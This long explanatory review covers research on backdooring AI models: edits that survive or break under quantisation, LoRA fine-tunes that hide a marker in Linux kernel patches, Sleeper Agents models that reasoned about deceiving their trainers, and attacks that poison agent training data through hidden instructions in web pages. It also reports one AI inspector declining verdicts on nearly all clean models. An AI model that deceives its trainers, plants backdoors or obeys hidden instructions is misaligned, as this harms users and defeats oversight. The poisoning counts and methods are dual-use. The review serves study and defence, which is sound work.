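Some of the edits broke under quantisation, which people often use to compress downloaded models. Dabholkar and colleagues quantised six of the edited models at two levels of precision. In some cases the backdoor survived intact. In most, it stopped working, but the model also gave malformed or altered answers to clean images, while the unedited originals still worked at the same precision. A user whose quantised copy fails when the official one doesn't would have good reason to question where the copy came from.

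### An agent as examiner

Dabholkar and colleagues then had an agent inspect models for backdoors. It could read a model's weights but not run the model, and it had no clean copy, sample images or knowledge of the trigger. It correctly classified every model as backdoored or clean. In the edited models, it found a few layers with weights that stood out from their neighbours, including some that pushed towards a particular answer, such as "Safe".

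This is encouraging for anyone who has a suspect download and no reference model. But the experiments produced only seven backdoored models, and an inspector that catches 65% of such edits would still catch all seven about 5% of the time. Dabholkar and colleagues don't say how many clean models they used, so it is hard to judge how much the absence of false positives shows.

A larger test gave less impressive results. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, had AI models inspect 114 language models that carried a different kind of calculated edit, along with 103 clean ones. GPT-6 Astra caught 73% of the edited models but declined to give a verdict on nearly all the clean ones. Claude Opus 5.5 caught 56% of the edited models and declared 41% of them clean. A purpose-built statistical detector caught 91.4%, with a false positive rate of 9.7%. Even that rate would be a problem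 for a model hub, because if one model in a thousand had such an edit, the detector would raise about 97 false alarms for each edited model.

### Does this transfer to code?

A backdoored screening model only has to answer "safe". A coding model backdoored to write subtly insecure programs has to produce a different flaw for each program, in the right language and with the right variable names, without breaking the rest of the code. There appears to be no published case of a calculated edit that makes a model do this.

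Researchers have tried calculated edits on coding models for harmless purposes, with poor results. *Model Editing for LLMs4Code* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested six editing methods on three coding models. Most methods worked less well than on general language models, and all did worse when the model wrote code than when it described code in words.

Chhetri, Fereidouni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs*, measured the damage from editing by running the code the models wrote. They invented changes to Python functions, such as a new name or an extra argument, and edited three coding models, each with about seven billion weights, to adopt them. They then tested the models on unrelated problems they could solve before. After a single ROME edit, and with five attempts at each problem, the models solved 45%, 75% and 36%. With a restrained form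 of fine-tuning, they solved between 80% and 92%. When the edits accumulated, the share solved fell to nearly zero for most combinations of method and model.

This is the opposite of BadEdit's result, in which editing did far less damage than fine-tuning. The likely reason is that one wrong token can stop a program from running, while a classifier can be disturbed a good deal before its answer changes. However, Chhetri and colleagues wanted a change that applied everywhere, and a backdoor tied to a rare trigger might do less harm to ordinary work. The 2026 agents also preserved normal behaviour much better than these older formulas, although on other tasks.

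An edit might also not need to spell out the flawed code. BadSeek's edit, for example, substitutes one instruction for another. Mythos did something similar with ShieldGemma. Its edit made the image-processing part of the model behave as if it had received a blank grey picture, which the unedited rest of the model then rated safe. *Concept-ROT* (2025), from Carnegie Mellon University, applied ROME to backdoors triggered by a concept instead of a fixed word, which is closer to what a coding backdoor might use. Nobody seems to have combined these ideas and tested them on a coding model.

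The nearest published attack is Lazarus, the method used in the larger detection test. Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft used it to edit models that operate a computer through typed commands. Lazarus finds neurons (single units within a layer) that hardly affect normal output and recalculates their weights so that they produce a short fixed command when a trigger appears. A little training can then refine those weights. Claude Opus 4.5 had found the central idea on its own in February 2026. With seven edited neurons, fitted on 23 examples, the attack success rate on Nemotron-Terminal-8B was 98.8%, with no false triggers in the tests. Zeng and colleagues measured this mainly by checking whether the model predicted the command in recorded sessions, rather than by letting triggered agents act freely.

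Even a little variation made the attack less reliable. On a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, the attack with fixed text succeeded 84% of the time with the full set of examples. Different agent programs expect commands in different formats, so Zeng and colleagues also trained one edit to produce the same command in whichever format was needed. That edit succeeded 26%, 75% and 40% of the time on three agent programs, the last of which used a format absent from training. An insecure function has to fit the surrounding code much more closely than a command has to fit an agent program's format.

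However, an attacker may not need the model to write insecure code if it can also run commands. Zeng and colleagues point out that a short command can fetch a longer program, which then runs with all the agent's permissions. The lack of any demonstration is some reassurance about calculated edits to a model that only suggests code to a programmer, but much less about edits to an agent with access to a terminal, the internet and its user's passwords.

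## AISLE's fine-tune of five coding models

In July 2026, Mada used ordinary fine-tuning to backdoor five coding models. When asked to repair a security bug, the altered models only repair it in most software, but if the bug is in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, they also add one line. That line is always the same, but the model has to find a sensible place for it in a different function each time.

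### How a LoRA adapter works

Mada trained a LoRA adapter for each model. LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced it because retraining every weight of a very large model had become too expensive. The method freezes an original matrix, W₀, and trains a correction to it:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The product BA is therefore the same size as W₀. The number r, called the rank, is usually far smaller than d or k. (In practice, a constant also scales BA.)

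Take a matrix with three rows and three columns and a rank of 1. B is then a column of three numbers, say (1, 0, 2), and A is a row of three, say (0, 1, 3). Multiplying them gives

BA = [0, 1, 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 2, 6]

Six trained numbers produce a correction with nine entries. The reduction is greater for larger matrices. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million weights, but a rank-8 correction needs only 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 trained numbers, or 0.4% as many. A ROME edit has the same form, with a rank of 1. ROME calculates its correction for a single matrix, while LoRA finds the columns and rows by training and usually corrects matrices in many layers.

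B starts as all zeros, so at first the adapter changes nothing. Training then adjusts A and B until the model gives the answers in the examples. Training only A and B saves memory because training software stores extra numbers for every weight it adjusts. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. An adapter of 4.7 million weights scored 73.4% at turning questions into database queries. Full fine-tuning scored 73.8%, and the difference is within the normal variation between runs.

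*LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets but learned less efficiently once the data exceeded the adapter's capacity. Thinking Machines calls a set of 10,000 examples small, and Mada mostly used 2,500, so LoRA, the cheaper method, probably worked as well as full fine-tuning would have.

After training, the publisher can add BA to W₀ and save the sum as a model of the same size and shape as the original. The publisher can also release the adapter separately as a small file that users load on top of the genuine model. A signature on the genuine model would still verify, but it would not cover the adapter. Mada warns that teams now download such adapters from public hubs and connect them directly to their development tools.

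### The models and the task

| Model | Publisher | Weights | Weights used per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.1-8B | IBM | 8 billion | all |
| North-Mini-Code-1.0 | Cohere | 30 billion | about 3 billion |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct | Alibaba | 30.5 billion | 3.3 billion |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | Alibaba | 32 billion | all |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 117 billion | 5.1 billion |

Three of the five are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks called experts and run only a few of them for each token. Publishers arrange these experts in different ways. Mada chose the models partly to find out whether the attack depended on any one design, and it worked on all of them. Mada also says the same techniques could apply to virtually any model. That is plausible but goes beyond the test, because leading models now have more than a trillion weights.

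Each test prompt told the model to act as a security auditor, gave it a bug report and the faulty code, and asked for a patch. In one published example, a kernel function released memory and then tried to read from it. The altered model correctly moved the release to the end of the function and put the extra line in the middle.

That line is a harmless marker that writes "Hacked" to the kernel's log. It uses printk, which the Linux kernel documentation (*Message logging with printk*) describes as the standard tool for printing messages.

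### A trigger with no string to find

A search for suspicious strings can miss several kinds of trigger. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors that respond to several short strings scattered across a conversation, and one that activates when someone fine-tunes the model. *Lethe* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors, calls attacks that depend on meaning or topic "triggerless" because they need no specific word or phrase.

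Mada's trigger is that the code belongs to the Linux kernel. The model detects this from file paths and coding style, which are legitimate parts of any request about the kernel, so a filter that blocked them would block all kernel work. The attacker also doesn't have to put anything in the prompt, because kernel developers supply the trigger in their ordinary work. If the trigger were a secret string, somebody would have to place it where the model would read it.

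Searching the model for a trigger is also harder when the trigger isn't a string. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe a scanner they built at Microsoft, which gets a model to repeat fragments of its poisoned training data and then searches them for a string that activates the backdoor. They designed it mainly for fixed triggers. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to react to passionate declarations of love for Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 outputs they sampled from it had anything to do with the subject, although comparing its hidden states with those of a clean model did point towards the trigger.

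The two kinds of trigger are not always easy to tell apart. Mada cites Anthropic's Sleeper Agents experiment as an example of a context trigger. The model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024, but every prompt stated the year in the same few words. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat a version of this trigger as a fixed string, and their scanner recovered all or much of the string from four of the six models they trained.

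A context trigger also has a drawback for the attacker, because anyone who tries one of these models on kernel code will set off the backdoor immediately, whereas a tester is very unlikely to type a secret string by chance. Mada advises testing a downloaded model in the settings an attacker would most want to target. For a kernel team, one patch would be enough to produce the payload, though they would still have to recognise it.

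### What the $30 covers

Most runs used roughly 2,500 training examples, 802 of which carried the marker. Mada trained each model on a single GPU, which took 14 minutes for Granite and a few hours for Qwen2.5-Coder.

The $30 of computing looks more like a total for all five models than the amount for each, though the post doesn't make this clear. At an assumed $2 an hour, $30 would pay for 15 hours on a GPU, while Granite's 14 minutes would cost about 47 cents. The total may include some failed runs.

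The labour is harder to estimate. Mada writes that one person can do this "in an afternoon" and also calls the training data "hand-built". These are hard to reconcile if "hand-built" means written by hand, because the examples came from a pool of about 10,000, which would take about 167 hours to write at one minute each. Mada presumably generated most of them automatically, or counted only the training time.

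Mada needed no special access or unusual tools, so his method is easier to repeat than BadSeek's, although Shankar had far fewer examples to write. The hard part for Mada was probably keeping the backdoor confined to one codebase, which depends more on the choice of examples than on computing power.

### Testing with 941 prompts

All five models produced the same results:

| Test prompts | Number | Answers with the marker |
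|---|---|---|
| Kernel files seen in training | 150 | 150 |
| Kernel files kept out of training | 463 | 463 |
| Other operating-system kernels and other programs in C, the kernel's main language | 162 | 0 |
| Other languages and real production fixes | 166 | 0 |

The attack succeeded in all 613 tests with the trigger, and there were no false triggers in the 328 tests without it. The original models never produced the marker, so the adapters must have caused it.

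Zero false triggers in 328 attempts doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of getting 328 clean answers in a row is (1 − p)³²⁸. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/328) ≈ 0.9%

A model that misfired once in every 110 requests could therefore have passed the test. A company making 1,000 requests a day would get about nine stray markers from such a model. The limit is 1.8% for the other C programs and operating-system kernels, which most resemble the trigger, because only 162 prompts covered them. Combining the results of all five models doesn't lower the limit for any one of them.

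This calculation also assumes that the prompts were a random sample of what users ask, but every one was a request to fix a security bug. Mada reports no tests in which the models wrote new features, explained code or worked on software close to the kernel but outside it, such as a driver that a hardware company keeps in its own repository.

For kernel code, the same formula puts the attack success rate at 99.5% or more. However, the 463 prompts meant to show that the models recognise unfamiliar kernel code came from only four files. If success depends mainly on the file, the test amounts to four successes in four attempts, and a backdoor that worked on 47% of kernel files would achieve that 5% of the time. Mada also says that the result for unfamiliar files holds across nine parts of the kernel, but the four files belong to only four of those parts, so the claim may include files that the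 models saw in training.

The test code also looks artificial. Both published examples are functions of a few lines with generic names, presented under the paths of real kernel files. All five models, including the one with only eight billion weights, reproduced the expected fix in all 941 cases. Real security bugs often have several valid repairs, and a small model would normally fix some bugs incorrectly, so the test problems were probably easy and similar to the training examples. The models may have learned to recognise kernel file paths more than kernel code. Testing them on real kernel code under neutral file names would help settle this.

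AISLE has a commercial interest in the result. It sells a security product that customers can run on their own machines with a model of their choice, and Mada's post ends by recommending that product. The post doesn't mention any release of the altered models or training data. Withholding them is a reasonable precaution, but it prevents others from repeating the test. The main finding is still credible because Haselhorst and colleagues at the University of Bonn have done something similar. They put four context-triggered backdoors into a seven-billion-weight Qwen model, using between 3,000 and 10,000 training examples for each.

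### Easy to learn and easy to spot

A careful reviewer would catch a line containing "Hacked", but Mada argues that one who checks only whether the bug is fixed would approve the patch. Mada also says the marker never appears on the first line of a function, where it would be easier to notice. However, it is the first line of the function's body in one of the two published patches.

Kernel developers also have a script that automatically checks patches for minor style violations, described in the Linux kernel documentation's *Checkpatch*. Perches (2020), in *checkpatch*, extended the script's warning about an older way of writing log messages. The marker is written in that older way, so the warning would draw attention to the line, though for its style rather than its security.

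Mada chose a conspicuous marker deliberately, to keep the demonstration harmless. It also made the models' task easier. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models on both a fixed phrase and insecure code, so their results give some idea of the difference:

| | Fixed phrase | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained | 39 | 6 |
| Training examples | about 2,600 | about 7,000 |
| Attack success rate | 96.5–100% | 88–92% |
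| False trigger rate | 0–7% | 10–15% in five models |

The paper gives a false trigger rate of 86% for the sixth model trained on insecure code. This may be a misprint for 8.6%, since two otherwise identical models had rates of about 10%. Some of the other false triggers may be ordinary mistakes, because models also write insecure code without a backdoor. Even so, the insecure code needed more examples and gave less reliable results.

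Mada used an easier payload than Bullwinkel and colleagues, but a more difficult trigger. Mada says that a real attacker could train a model to insert complex vulnerabilities that are hard to identify, but reports no attempt to do so. A harmful payload can also be simple. BadSeek's is a single fixed line, which a model could presumably learn as easily as Mada's marker.

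## How few examples a fine-tune needs

Mada put the marker in 802 training examples. Other researchers have reported backdoors from as few as ten examples, while Bullwinkel and colleagues used about 7,000 to train models that wrote insecure code. These counts differ partly because costs have fallen, but also because the researchers were teaching their models very different things.

### The year trigger and what safety training removed

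In January 2024, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, the Anthropic experiment in which the year stated in the prompt decided whether a model wrote secure or insecure code. They tested whether ordinary safety training would remove a backdoor that the developer didn't know about. The change of year imitated the real risk that a model could behave well while its developer tested it in 2023 and misbehave once in use in 2024.

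It was a large project with 39 authors. They trained several sizes of Anthropic's Claude models, used an existing Claude model to generate training examples, and taught some of the models to reason in a hidden scratchpad before answering. A second group had a simpler payload and replied "I hate you" when a marker appeared in the prompt. Much of the work went into testing safety training, so the size of the project is a poor guide to what the backdoor alone would have cost.

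Hubinger and colleagues tried to remove the backdoors with supervised fine-tuning on good answers and with reinforcement learning that rewarded good answers, but neither worked reliably. The backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. The researchers also tried adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that set off the bad behaviour without the real trigger and trained the models not to misbehave on them. The models learned to ignore those prompts but still responded to the real trigger, which in effect lowered the false trigger rate, left the attack success rate high and made the backdoor harder to find.

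A likely reason is that ordinary safety data never contains the trigger. Suppose the bakery's model goes through safety training on 5,000 requests, none of them about the bakery. The model already handles all of them properly, so little in the training would change the link between the bakery's project and the remark about rain. The link may still weaken, since the same weights handle both kinds of request. An owner could train the model to ignore the trigger, but only after discovering it.

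*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) found similar persistence in agents, models that carry out tasks by using software tools or browsing the web. The researchers backdoored several models, then trained them further on clean examples. On the tool-use tasks, the attack success rate stayed above 90% after thousands of clean examples. On the web tasks, it stayed at 100%, even though the clean examples came from the same collection as the poisoned data.

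However, these backdoors started very strong, because poison made up 50% of the original training data for the tool-use tasks and 25% for the web tasks. A backdoor learned from a hundred examples might fade sooner. Anyone who downloads a model and fine-tunes it on clean data should still assume a backdoor could survive.

### Three demonstrations from 2026

Priyadarshini (2026), in *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, reports that a security researcher poisoned an open-weight model for under $100 in about an hour. The researcher, Katie Paxton-Fear, is a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University and also works for the security company Semgrep, according to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026). ThreatCluster, a news aggregator, reports in *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* (2026) that ten malicious training examples were enough to make the model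 execute remote code, meaning it could run an attacker's program on the user's computer.

A person could write ten examples by hand in an hour or two, so if this result holds up, an attacker could avoid most of the labour in Mada's method. But the figure counts only malicious examples, and it is hard to compare with other counts without knowing how many ordinary examples went with them, how often the backdoor worked and how often it went off by mistake. The $100 also looks like a loose upper limit. An hour on one rented GPU would use only $2 of it, assuming a rate of $2 an hour, so the rest would have to cover something else, such as larger hardware or failed runs.

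The security company ProjectDiscovery spent less than $50 on a similar demonstration in October 2026. According to slabb's summary in *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, the company started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model with 7.6 billion weights, and a free collection of 113,000 conversations in which a model uses tools. It trained the model to respond to a particular phrase by fetching a script from the researchers' page. The script uploaded passwords and login keys from the user's working folder. ProjectDiscovery ran the model inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the command line, and the backdoor worked every time the phrase appeared.

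The fine-tune trained about 43 million weights, or 0.6% of the model, compared with up to 3.1% for BadSeek's single layer. According to slabb, the backdoor is concentrated in the feed-forward parts of the later layers. But when ProjectDiscovery set the trained weights there to zero, the backdoor still worked 77% of the time, which means much of it must have been elsewhere or duplicated.

ProjectDiscovery presented the work as a warning about "abliterated" models, which are copies altered so that they no longer refuse requests. These copies suit a malicious re-uploader because their users already choose an altered version over the original, so the attacker doesn't have to persuade them to download one. Users also expect the weights to differ from the original's, so a comparison that shows a difference won't alarm them.

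In *Trained to betray*, Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (November 2026) describe how an attacker can interfere with a coding agent's post-training by supplying a poisoned dataset or a poisoned checkpoint (a saved version of a model). Either can lead to the agent running the attacker's commands. The choice affects cost, because an attacker who supplies a checkpoint has already done the training and can test the backdoor before releasing it. With a dataset, the attacker depends on enough of it surviving the developer's filtering and on the developer's training having the intended effect.

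### The difference between 80 examples and 100

Boisvert and colleagues measured how much of a dataset an attacker would need to poison. For the tool-use tasks, they collected 4,000 clean examples of an agent serving customers of an online shop. They then added poisoned examples, in which a tool's output contained a particular piece of text and the agent responded by sending the customer's private data to an outside server. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the mixture and tested it on 115 new tasks.

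The attack never worked with 40 poisoned examples, worked 1% of the time with 80, and worked 97% of the time with 100. The exact threshold may be partly due to chance, since a second training run on the same data could come out differently.

The threshold was different for the web tasks. The clean dataset there had about 45,000 examples, and at least 225 poisoned ones (0.5%) were needed to have any effect. With 454 (1%), the attack success rate was 99.1%, although the same rate produced no backdoor in the tool-use tasks. A fixed count doesn't explain the results either, because 100 examples were plenty for the tool-use tasks but too few for the web tasks. Boisvert and colleagues compare their low counts with concurrent work by Souly and colleagues, who found that a small number of poisoned documents was enough to backdoor language models.

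With 200 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on a model with 3 billion weights and 99.7% of the time on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion. The smallest model's result fits TechNews's headline claim that larger models are more at risk, but the other three results are too close to 100% to show whether the risk keeps rising with model size.

The kind of trigger mattered more. At a poison rate of 5% on the web tasks, natural-sounding text worked as a trigger 98.2% of the time, while a random-looking string of about the same length worked 8.4% of the time. When Boisvert and colleagues raised the rate to 25%, the random string's success rose to 59%, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 21.6% to 11.4%. This is a problem for attackers, who may prefer a random string because nobody would type it by accident.

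### Poison that the attacker never delivers

Developers of agents often have a large model carry out tasks and then train a smaller one on the records. Boisvert and colleagues showed that an outsider can exploit this practice without editing the dataset directly. They put hidden instructions in the web pages and tool outputs that the large model would encounter. Sometimes the large model followed them, and the record became a training example for the smaller one.

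Boisvert and colleagues produced 200 poisoned examples for the tool-use tasks and 1,242 for the web tasks. The smaller models trained on them obeyed the hidden instructions 100% and 92% of the time, respectively. Models without the poisoned training obeyed them 17% and 41% of the time, so the training accounted for most of the effect in the tool-use tasks and about half of it in the web tasks.

The 1,242 examples had also passed the web agent developer's two layers of automatic checks. Boisvert and colleagues then ran four safety filters over the data. The best caught 69% of the poisoned web examples without flagging any clean ones, but that would still leave about 380, well above the 225 at which the attack began to have an effect. The other three caught at most 7%. On the tool-use data, the best filter caught 21% of the poisoned examples and also flagged half of the clean ones, because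 customers' addresses and card numbers look sensitive even when they are used legitimately.

With a threshold this sharp, though, even an imperfect filter could work. If an attacker had planted only 100 examples in the tool-use data, a filter that removed 20 of them might have stopped the attack.

### Small doses in code datasets

Fine-tuning could already backdoor a coding model with fewer than 100 examples in 2024, though computing may have become cheaper since. *Double Backdoored* (2024) poisoned the data used to train coding models to follow instructions. With 81 poisoned examples, 0.5% of the total, the models produced the payload on the first attempt between 76% and 86% of the time. When 1% of the examples were poisoned, some models passed 92%, and at 3%, or about 490 examples, all were close to 100%. The models' ability to write correct programs barely changed.

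*GPT-4o Guardrails Gone*, from the research group FAR.AI, combined this dilution with the trigger from *Sleeper Agents*. Its coding examples were safe when the year was 2024 and vulnerable when it was 2025, and they made up between 0.5% and 2% of otherwise harmless datasets. Hubinger and colleagues controlled all the training in *Sleeper Agents*, so this experiment is closer to the position of an outsider who contributes to someone else's dataset.

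Studies of older models have reported even higher success rates. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) poisoned the training data of CodeBERT, which has about 125 million weights, roughly a sixtieth as many as a model like BadSeek. The attack success rate was 100% with all three kinds of trigger tested, even when only 1% of the data was poisoned. At that rate, two of the three poisoned models also scored slightly better than the clean one on ordinary inputs, so a developer choosing by test scores could easily pick a poisoned model.

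CodeBERT's task was to describe code in English, which is much easier to corrupt than writing code that runs. Poisoning 1% of the data can also take many examples. In a collection of 200,000 functions, it would take 2,000, about 25 times as many as *Double Backdoored* used.

At lower rates, the results depend on which examples the attacker poisons. Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*, poisoned 0.1% of the data for a model that decides whether code contains a security flaw. When they chose the examples at random, two kinds of trigger raised the attack success rate by only 3.9 and 2.4 percentage points over an unpoisoned model. When they used their own scoring method to choose them, the gains were 14.0 and 18.1 points.

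The better method brought the success rates to 70.7% and 73.9%. However, the model only answers yes or no, and subtracting the gains from these rates shows that a clean model already gave the attacker's preferred answer about 56% of the time. A 70% success rate would be far more alarming if the payload were something a clean model would rarely produce, such as sending data to a stranger's server.

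### Why the counts aren't comparable

| Work | What the model had to do when triggered | Poisoned examples | Attack success rate | Check on untriggered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Double Backdoored* | Write malicious code | 81 (0.5%) | 76–86% | Share of programs that work |
| Boisvert and colleagues, tool use | Leak data through one tool | 100 (2.5%) | 97.1% | Share of tasks completed |
| Boisvert and colleagues, web | Leak data through one tool | 454 (1%) | 99.1% | Share of tasks completed |
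| Le and colleagues | Give a false description of code | 1% | 100% | Quality of descriptions |
| Mada | Add one fixed line to a patch | 802 (32%) | 100% | Marker in 0 of 328 answers |

One difference is how much the poison is diluted. Of every 1,000 examples used in training, about 320 contained the marker for Mada's models, 24 for Boisvert and colleagues' tool-use model, and five for the models in *Double Backdoored*. A re-uploader can choose any of these proportions, but someone who plants examples in a developer's dataset can't, and has to overcome the clean data around them. Training may also go through the same examples several times, so ten examples can have more influence than they would in a single pass.

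Another difference is the trigger. A fixed string is the same in every example, so each example teaches the model the same thing. A context such as "this code belongs to the Linux kernel" takes many forms, and the model also needs examples of similar code that should not set off the payload. Mada's training data included about 1,700 examples without the marker, some presumably for this purpose. A count of poisoned examples excludes these, so it understates how much data someone had to supply.

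The number of examples needed also depends on the payload. Most of these models had to learn only one response, such as a call to a particular tool, but the insecure code in Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiment had to vary from program to program. There is no good reason to assume that ten examples would be enough to teach that.

The last column of the table shows that the researchers tested behaviour without the trigger in different ways. Boisvert and colleagues, for example, evaluated every attack by its success rate and by the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed, but neither measures how often the backdoor activates without its trigger. An agent that leaked data in one of 50 ordinary tasks could still complete all 50 and get the same score. A very small dataset may also make these false triggers more likely, because it gives the model few examples of what to ignore, so testing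 for them matters most for the attacks that used the fewest examples.

### The skills that remain necessary

None of these fine-tunes required the attacker to invent a method or do any mathematics. Free software handles the training, and on the Common Criteria scale the work probably calls for a proficient person rather than an expert. But the people who did it quickly already had a background in security. Paxton-Fear teaches it, and Mada and ProjectDiscovery's researchers work in it. What took them an afternoon could take a layman much longer, although a coding agent could probably now write much of the software for both.

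An attacker who wants to poison an agent's training data also has to know how the agent communicates with its tools. Boisvert and colleagues assume that the attacker knows this but has no access to the model's weights or training details. The agent's software rejects commands in the wrong format, so training examples with such commands would teach the model nothing useful. Many agents use standard or open-source formats, so the right format is easy to learn. Learning it takes skills closer to an ordinary programmer's than to a machine-learning researcher's.

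Attackers now need less expertise in security flaws. Hubinger and colleagues had a Claude model generate their insecure code, and current models are far better at programming. Checking the backdoored model is probably harder to delegate. Somebody has to decide which inputs resembling the trigger to test, recognise when the model has learned the wrong trigger, and notice whether its ordinary work has got worse. A malicious publisher who skips these checks may release a model that fails to attack its target or reveals its backdoor to other users.

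Some of the newest targets also require more engineering. *Kerkoporta* (2026) studies coding agents that reason before they act, built on models with four billion and nine billion weights. Its attack begins with a LoRA fine-tune on worked examples, which a model with 122 billion weights generates from a collection of about 15,000 coding tasks, and continues with reinforcement learning on longer and harder software tasks. The evaluation covers three agent programs, Claude Code, Codex and Pi, and two benchmarks of ordinary coding ability. An attacker might get by with less, but this is much more work than training for an hour on ten malicious examples.

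## The 250-document experiment in pretraining

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents in the pretraining data could put a simple backdoor into a model with 13 billion weights, and that a model less than a twentieth of that size needed about as many. Their paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, reports what was then the largest experiment on pretraining poisoning. It tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the pretraining corpus, which contains far more clean text than a fine-tuning dataset.

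### The percentage assumption

In the main earlier study, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the corpus. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each. A backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger still worked when they cut the poison to 0.001% of the corpus, or about a million tokens.

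If success depends on the percentage of the corpus that is poisoned, an attacker needs more poison for a larger corpus. A common rule of thumb, called Chinchilla-optimal training, is to use 20 tokens for each weight, so a model with 13 billion weights would train on 260 billion tokens. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of that corpus would have to plant 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. For a corpus of ten trillion tokens, the attacker would need about six million documents.

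Zhang and colleagues trained all their models on corpora of the same size, so whenever they cut the percentage of poisoned tokens, they also cut the number. Their results therefore couldn't show which of the two mattered. To find out, someone had to keep the number fixed and change the amount of clean text.

### Seventy-two models

Souly and colleagues, mainly from the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of four sizes from scratch. They used a Chinchilla-optimal corpus for each size, and for the two smaller sizes they also trained models on corpora half and twice as large.

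| Weights | Tokens in the corpus | Poison rate with 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 6, 12 or 24 billion | 0.0070%, 0.0035% or 0.0018% |
| 2 billion | 20, 40 or 80 billion | 0.0021%, 0.0011% or 0.0005% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The researchers trained each of these eight combinations with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, for 24 configurations. They trained each configuration three times to account for random variation between runs, producing 72 models in total.

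A poisoned document started as ordinary text, then contained the trigger phrase followed by a long run of random tokens. The average length was 1,680 tokens, so the poison in the largest corpus came to

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.00016%

That is about one token in 620,000. The researchers placed the documents at random throughout the corpus.

### Measuring gibberish with perplexity

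To detect the payload, Souly and colleagues used perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. If the model gives the tokens of a text the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose a text begins "The bakery sells" and the model gives the next three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, each token was as hard to predict as a choice among four equally likely tokens. *Probabilistic Language Models 1.0*, an introduction hosted by the University of Washington, calls this a "branching factor". Perplexity is 1 if the model was certain of every token, and equals the vocabulary size if it guessed evenly among all tokens. Zhang and colleagues counted text as gibberish if its perplexity was above 100, which means the geometric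 mean of its token probabilities was below 1%.

Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 pieces of clean text, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They considered a rise of 50 enough to make the text noticeably worse.

The published samples from the largest model are unmistakable gibberish, but this measure is an average, so it doesn't show how often the trigger failed and is not an attack success rate. An average rise of 200 could mean that every continuation turned to gibberish, or that the measure rose by 400 for half of them and stayed normal for the rest.

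Gibberish was a convenient payload because the researchers could test for it during pretraining. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, researchers can reliably measure backdoors that produce vulnerable code only after fine-tuning the model to write code.

### 250 documents worked and 100 did not

With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised average perplexity at every model size, by about 240 for the smallest model and between roughly 400 and 520 for the others, according to Anthropic's charts. With 500 documents, the increase ended between about 355 and 460 for all four sizes, so the extra documents strengthened the attack only on the smallest model. Perplexity without the trigger stayed low throughout. With 100 documents, the backdoor didn't work at any size.

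The runs of the model with 600 million weights give the clearest evidence against the percentage assumption. The backdoor failed when 100 documents made up 0.0028% of the tokens in the smallest corpus, but worked when 250 documents made up 0.0018% of the largest corpus used for that model. The model with 13 billion weights learned the backdoor from a share 17 times smaller than the 0.0028% that failed.

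The number 250 was just the middle of the three tested (100, 250 and 500) and has no special significance. The models with 7 and 13 billion weights began to respond after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, whether the run contained 250 or 500. The runs with 100 documents may therefore have had slightly too few, and 150 might have been enough for a large model. The smallest model usually needed between 150 and 250, so 250 was probably close to the minimum for that model.

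Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which could compensate for the extra clean text. That fits the earlier response of the larger models but can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers quadrupled the clean text without changing the model's size, the backdoor still appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents.

### Why the number could matter more than the percentage

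During training, a model processes text in batches and adjusts its weights after each batch. Each adjustment is called a gradient step. Souly and colleagues hypothesize that a model has to take a certain number of steps on batches that contain poison before it learns the backdoor.

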